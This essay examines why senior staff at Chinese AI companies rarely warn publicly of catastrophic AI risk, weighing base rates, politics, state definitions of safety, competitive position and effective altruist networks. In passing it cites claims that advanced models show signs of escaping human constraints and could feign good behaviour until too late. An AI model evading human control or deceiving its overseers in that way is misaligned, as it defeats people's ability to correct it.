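The fair comparison is with scientists who warned of the danger while working for Western companies, and until recently there were few. Ilya Sutskever was one, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate of the risk is above 10%, is another. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's serving chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted in an essay, *An Alien Mind*, that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align AI systems (观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026)). Yann LeCun dismissed the danger throughout his years at Meta, as did Andrew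 Ng while he was chief scientist of Baidu.

Many of the Western insiders who worry about AI were hired to work on its safety. The business site Huxiu remarked that earlier warnings had come mostly from people who worked on AI's brakes, whereas Coxon had worked on the accelerator, the initial training that gives a model its abilities. A company with few safety researchers will have fewer worried insiders, even if its other employees hold the same opinions as their counterparts in California.

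When few people speak out anywhere, finding none in a small group means little. Suppose that 3 in 100 senior company scientists warn publicly of catastrophe, and that each decides separately. The chance of finding no such person among 20 is

$$(1-0.03)^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

So someone who knows of 20 senior scientists at Chinese companies and has heard no warning from any of them has learned almost nothing about whether China differs from the West. This result depends heavily on the assumed rate and the number of people checked.

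| Share of company scientists who speak out | Chance of finding none among 20 | Chance of finding none among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 3% | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% | Almost nil |
| 20% | 1% | Almost nil |

The 3% rate is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for American companies in 2026. In July, 533 people at Anthropic signed the statement Pacing the Frontier. If they were 3% of the staff, Anthropic would have had nearly 18,000 employees. The signatories weren't all scientists, let alone senior ones, and their willingness to sign partly reflects something particular to Anthropic. Still, a sample of 20, which was uninformative in 2023, would be more useful now.

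The assumption that people decide independently whether to speak out is also doubtful. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon within an hour, and others followed. If one person speaking out prompts others to do the same, we would expect many people to voice worry at some companies and none at others, so silence at several Chinese companies is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The count also depends on the standard used. If signing the Beijing red lines is enough, at least two of the 20 qualify, Zhang Peng and Li Hang. At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding two or more is only 12%, so Chinese companies would look unusually worried. But a great many Americans would also qualify by that standard. Under a stricter one, such as having stated a belief that AI may well kill everyone, several Americans qualify but nobody in China is on record as doing so.

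The contrast is clearest among company heads. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023. In September 2026, according to Nanfengchuang, Dario Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI's abilities, and Sam Altman said that a 10% chance of killing everyone was unacceptable. No head of a Chinese developer is known to have said anything so strong. With only a handful of companies on each side, the difference is clear without statistics, but interpreting it requires asking how the three American and British heads came to run AI companies.

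### Who works where

China's most eminent AI scientists had established themselves in universities before companies like DeepSeek existed. Andrew Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004, whereas Zhipu dates from 2019 and Moonshot and DeepSeek from 2023. In the West, Google and Facebook hired Hinton and LeCun in 2013 and gave them research laboratories. If a senior scientist's standing makes a warning possible or newsworthy, China's warnings should come mainly from universities, and they do. A company founder who is also a professor should likewise be more outspoken than other founders, and Tang is, though he is only one person.

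The founders are also younger, and Yang, for example, is in his early thirties. Hinton had a Turing Award, a pension and an audience that would listen to him whether or not Google approved. A founder who frightened his investors might lose his company and the press attention that came with it.

But youth can't be much of an obstacle by itself. Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned, and he left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. Amodei and Altman aren't elderly either. Coxon did have many colleagues who already agreed with him, some of them senior enough to back him in public, and a worried engineer in Hangzhou may not.

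Emigration might have removed the researchers most likely to worry about catastrophic risk. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Emigration lowers the number of worried researchers in China, but it lowers their share only if they are more likely to leave than other researchers.

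Nobody appears to have shown that worried researchers leave at a higher rate than others, and most people who move to California go for the pay, the computing power or a doctorate. Some return, including Yao Shunyu (not known to be related to Andrew Yao), who left OpenAI and now works for Tencent. At the Beijing summit he complained that Chinese researchers preferred safe problems, meaning ones that somebody else had already shown could be solved.

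### What it costs to speak

Chinese executives have reason to be careful about what they say in public. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, and days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from going ahead with what would have been the largest share sale in history. Developers also have to register their public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content. A founder who said publicly that his own product might kill everyone would give the regulator reason to question whether he should be selling it.

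Commercial pressure alone explains little, because American companies face it too. Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Anthropic was also preparing a share sale when Amodei and Hubinger gave their warnings. The explanation has to be political, and the simplest version is that Beijing doesn't let people talk about AI destroying humanity.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, makes that hard to believe. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026 under the name Qing Yuan, lists dangers including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and weapons that leave commanders too little time to think. The author then describes an "even more alarming" danger, writing that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping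 human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival.

This is recognisably Good and Bostrom's argument, and it appeared in one of the most authoritative publications in China. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again eleven days later, so publishing it was hardly a mistake. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considered it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet that authoritative. Other readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and some thought the Chinese phrase meant only a burst of intelligence. Even on the most cautious reading, the passage shows that the party doesn't forbid the topic.

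Chinese media had been reporting the American warnings freely for two months by then, although the party can print things it wouldn't tolerate from a businessman. Huxiu covered Coxon's resignation at once and put the chance of human extinction in its summary. Nanfengchuang's article had the headline "Pulling the plug won't help either". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in the same month that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers described.

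DeepSeek's staff have also tested the limits of what they can say publicly. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) wrote that Chen had touched on a subject Beijing had spent years trying to suppress, but Chen was speaking on a stage the government had provided. Liu Shengyu's post was still online five days after publication, and a state-owned newspaper had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to take it down. Liu broke off at one point because he was worried about the censors, but he had been describing a communist future of abundance, not the dangers of AI.

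An executive can't easily ask for a slowdown. Lee reports that when Amodei proposed one in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media described it as a Cold War playbook. Consistent with this, the *Qiushi* essay never suggests that developers should go more slowly, even though it raises the possibility that humanity might not survive. It recommends sharing safety tools, drawing red lines and starting international co-operation on easy subjects such as disaster relief. It also attacks unnamed countries for using export controls and treating everything about AI as a security matter.

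A Chinese founder who repeated Amodei's proposal would therefore contradict his own government and appear to side with a foreign rival who supports keeping advanced chips out of China. This deterrent fits the record better than a ban on the subject does, because Tang could write about aligning superintelligence and Yang could concede that AI might destroy civilisation, but neither asked anyone to stop. The same people might speak differently if the demand seemed to come from inside China. Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that this happened with climate change, which Chinese officials came to treat as their own problem in the late 2000s, and that AI safety needs a similar change.

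If founders had been waiting for the party's permission, their statements should have become bolder after 16 November. Yang's remark appeared thirteen days later, but it was one cautious sentence in answer to a question. Tang and Liu had spoken before the essay came out. A few weeks is too short to tell whether founders are becoming bolder.

### When the state decides what safety means

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Lee argues that Americans debate whether to put safety before speed, while in China the tension is between speed and the party's control over information and society. She cites a September 2026 essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political ones such as a fake video of a senior leader that might set off unrest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) likewise finds that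 China's official idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

On this account, a Chinese company has little to gain from forming its own view of catastrophic risk. The state tells it what counts as unsafe, and a chatbot's answer about a forbidden political subject is the offence most likely to ruin it, so its safety staff will mostly work on preventing such answers. They might also do other safety work without publicizing it. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for dangerous abilities but doesn't publish the results. Chinese companies have also signed a domestic safety pledge, and Zhipu signed an international one in Seoul.

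In parts of his letter, Tang seems to accept this arrangement. He wrote that AI must serve human welfare and national strategy, and that Zhipu would build ethics, social norms and national law into the values of its models. Amodei probably would not list national law among the things that make AI safe for humanity.

The explanation accounts well for a lack of independent statements and for safety work done out of public view. It accounts less well for a lack of concern about loss of control, because the state now includes that risk in its definition. The Cyberspace Administration's latest governance framework covers both loss of control and the use of AI to make biological weapons, and Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must remain under human control. If companies only repeat what officials say, they should soon be talking about loss of control much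 more.

### The view from second place

Someone who expects to be the first to build a dangerous machine has more reason to worry than someone who expects to copy it a few months later. Chinese companies have mostly seen themselves as followers. At the Beijing summit, Tang said that the gap with the United States might be widening, since the best American models are closed and outsiders can't easily compare them with China's open ones. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, thought the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American companies used much of theirs for research into the next generation, while his own team used nearly all of its share to meet existing commitments.

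A researcher at a company that is behind can tell himself that any catastrophe will happen in California first, and that his own restraint would change nothing. Liu's post contains the second thought almost word for word. If this explanation is right, concern should also grow as a company catches up, and Tang's case fits. In January he was worried about falling behind. By July, when the business site 36Kr judged that Zhipu's newest model had matched or passed leading American ones on several core measures, he was writing about the need to align superintelligence. The foreign model he mentioned, which its developer had withheld as too risky, may have influenced him as much as Zhipu's progress did.

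People working behind the frontier can still be alarmed, though. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen had nothing like a frontier model at hand when they wrote in 2021 that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Being behind seems to weaken the motive more for a company's staff, who would have to give something up, than for a professor.

A related claim is that Chinese companies haven't expected very powerful AI. Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen experts for *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that some people in the field long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI is near and will change everything. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI, though not in superintelligence. If so, their view would resemble Bengio's before ChatGPT.

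It doesn't describe Zhipu. Tang's letter discusses superintelligence at some length and includes a calculation from Google DeepMind. If there were about 1,000 human-level AI systems running and the number grew tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. They would think much faster than people and freely copy what they learned to one another, so together they would amount to a superintelligence even if no single one surpassed a person. This ability to share knowledge by copying also alarmed Hinton, but Tang concluded that Zhipu should advance faster and spend more on safety as it did.

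Many people in China also trust the state to deal with a machine that goes wrong. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the likely response in Beijing as pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. The power to shut down a city's network is an advantage that Western governments lack, but it would be of limited use against software that had already copied itself abroad, or against a system clever enough to behave well until it was too late, the possibility Huang and Gao wrote about.

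### Fewer friends in the movement

Effective altruists and rationalists were an early influence on the Western companies whose leaders worry most about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. OpenAI and Anthropic both had early funding and staff ties to effective altruism. People who already feared the technology helped found these companies, which then hired others who shared that fear, but no leading Chinese developer had such founders.

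If these networks matter, Western technology companies with weaker links to them should look more like Chinese ones. To a fair extent they do, judging by LeCun at Meta and Jensen Huang at Nvidia. Elon Musk's AI company is a partial exception, but Musk had read Bostrom before he founded it. These companies share a country, language and legal system with Anthropic and OpenAI, so comparing them is better evidence than any comparison with China. But the comparison can't separate the networks' influence from people's choice of employer, because someone who fears superintelligence would rather work for Anthropic than for Nvidia.

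The ideas have reached China. In August 2026, a Sina Finance column by Yu Huashen explained existential risk and longtermism to ordinary business readers, drawing on research institutes at Oxford, including Bostrom's. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) mentions several recent projects to translate rationalist and AI safety writing into Chinese. Its author, who left China at age four and offers only intuitions and anecdotes, expects obstacles, including a deep cynicism about other people's motives and a nationalism rooted in the memory of foreign humiliation.

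In Seoul in the summer of 2026, Irene Zhang explained Amodei's views to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years. He couldn't believe that a chief executive simply meant what he said. Zhang traces the earnestness of American discussion partly to effective altruism, and finds that Chinese analysts tend to look for a financial or political motive behind it. Commenters on Liu's post dismissed Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Effective altruism may therefore have supplied Chinese companies with the argument about catastrophic risk while also giving people there a reason to distrust it, because the movement is associated with Anthropic, which many Chinese technologists have come to regard as an enemy.

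### Which explanations need effective altruism

Most of the reasons such figures appear rarer inside Chinese companies don't depend on effective altruism. Without the movement, Yao would still have gone to Tsinghua, Yang would still be young and dependent on investors, and the party would still define what safety means. Chinese companies would still have less computing power, some of their best researchers would still leave, and English speakers would still miss what people say in Chinese. Chinese companies would probably still produce fewer public warnings than Chinese universities, as they do now.

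Only one of these explanations, the absence of effective altruist networks in China, depends directly on effective altruism, and it does so only partly. Legg's worry came from the older rationalist community, and Sutskever and Pachocki may have needed only a close view of their own models. The political damage from asking for a slowdown also depends slightly on effective altruism, because the request would look less foreign if it hadn't come from Anthropic.

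Where senior scientists work and the state's control over what safety means best explain why so few people at Chinese companies say anything memorable. The politics of a slowdown best explains why those who do speak stop short of asking for restraint. The missing networks matter most for the heads of companies, where the difference between China and the West is largest and the Western figures are least typical of scientists. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to exist than of whether scientists in either place can become frightened on their own.
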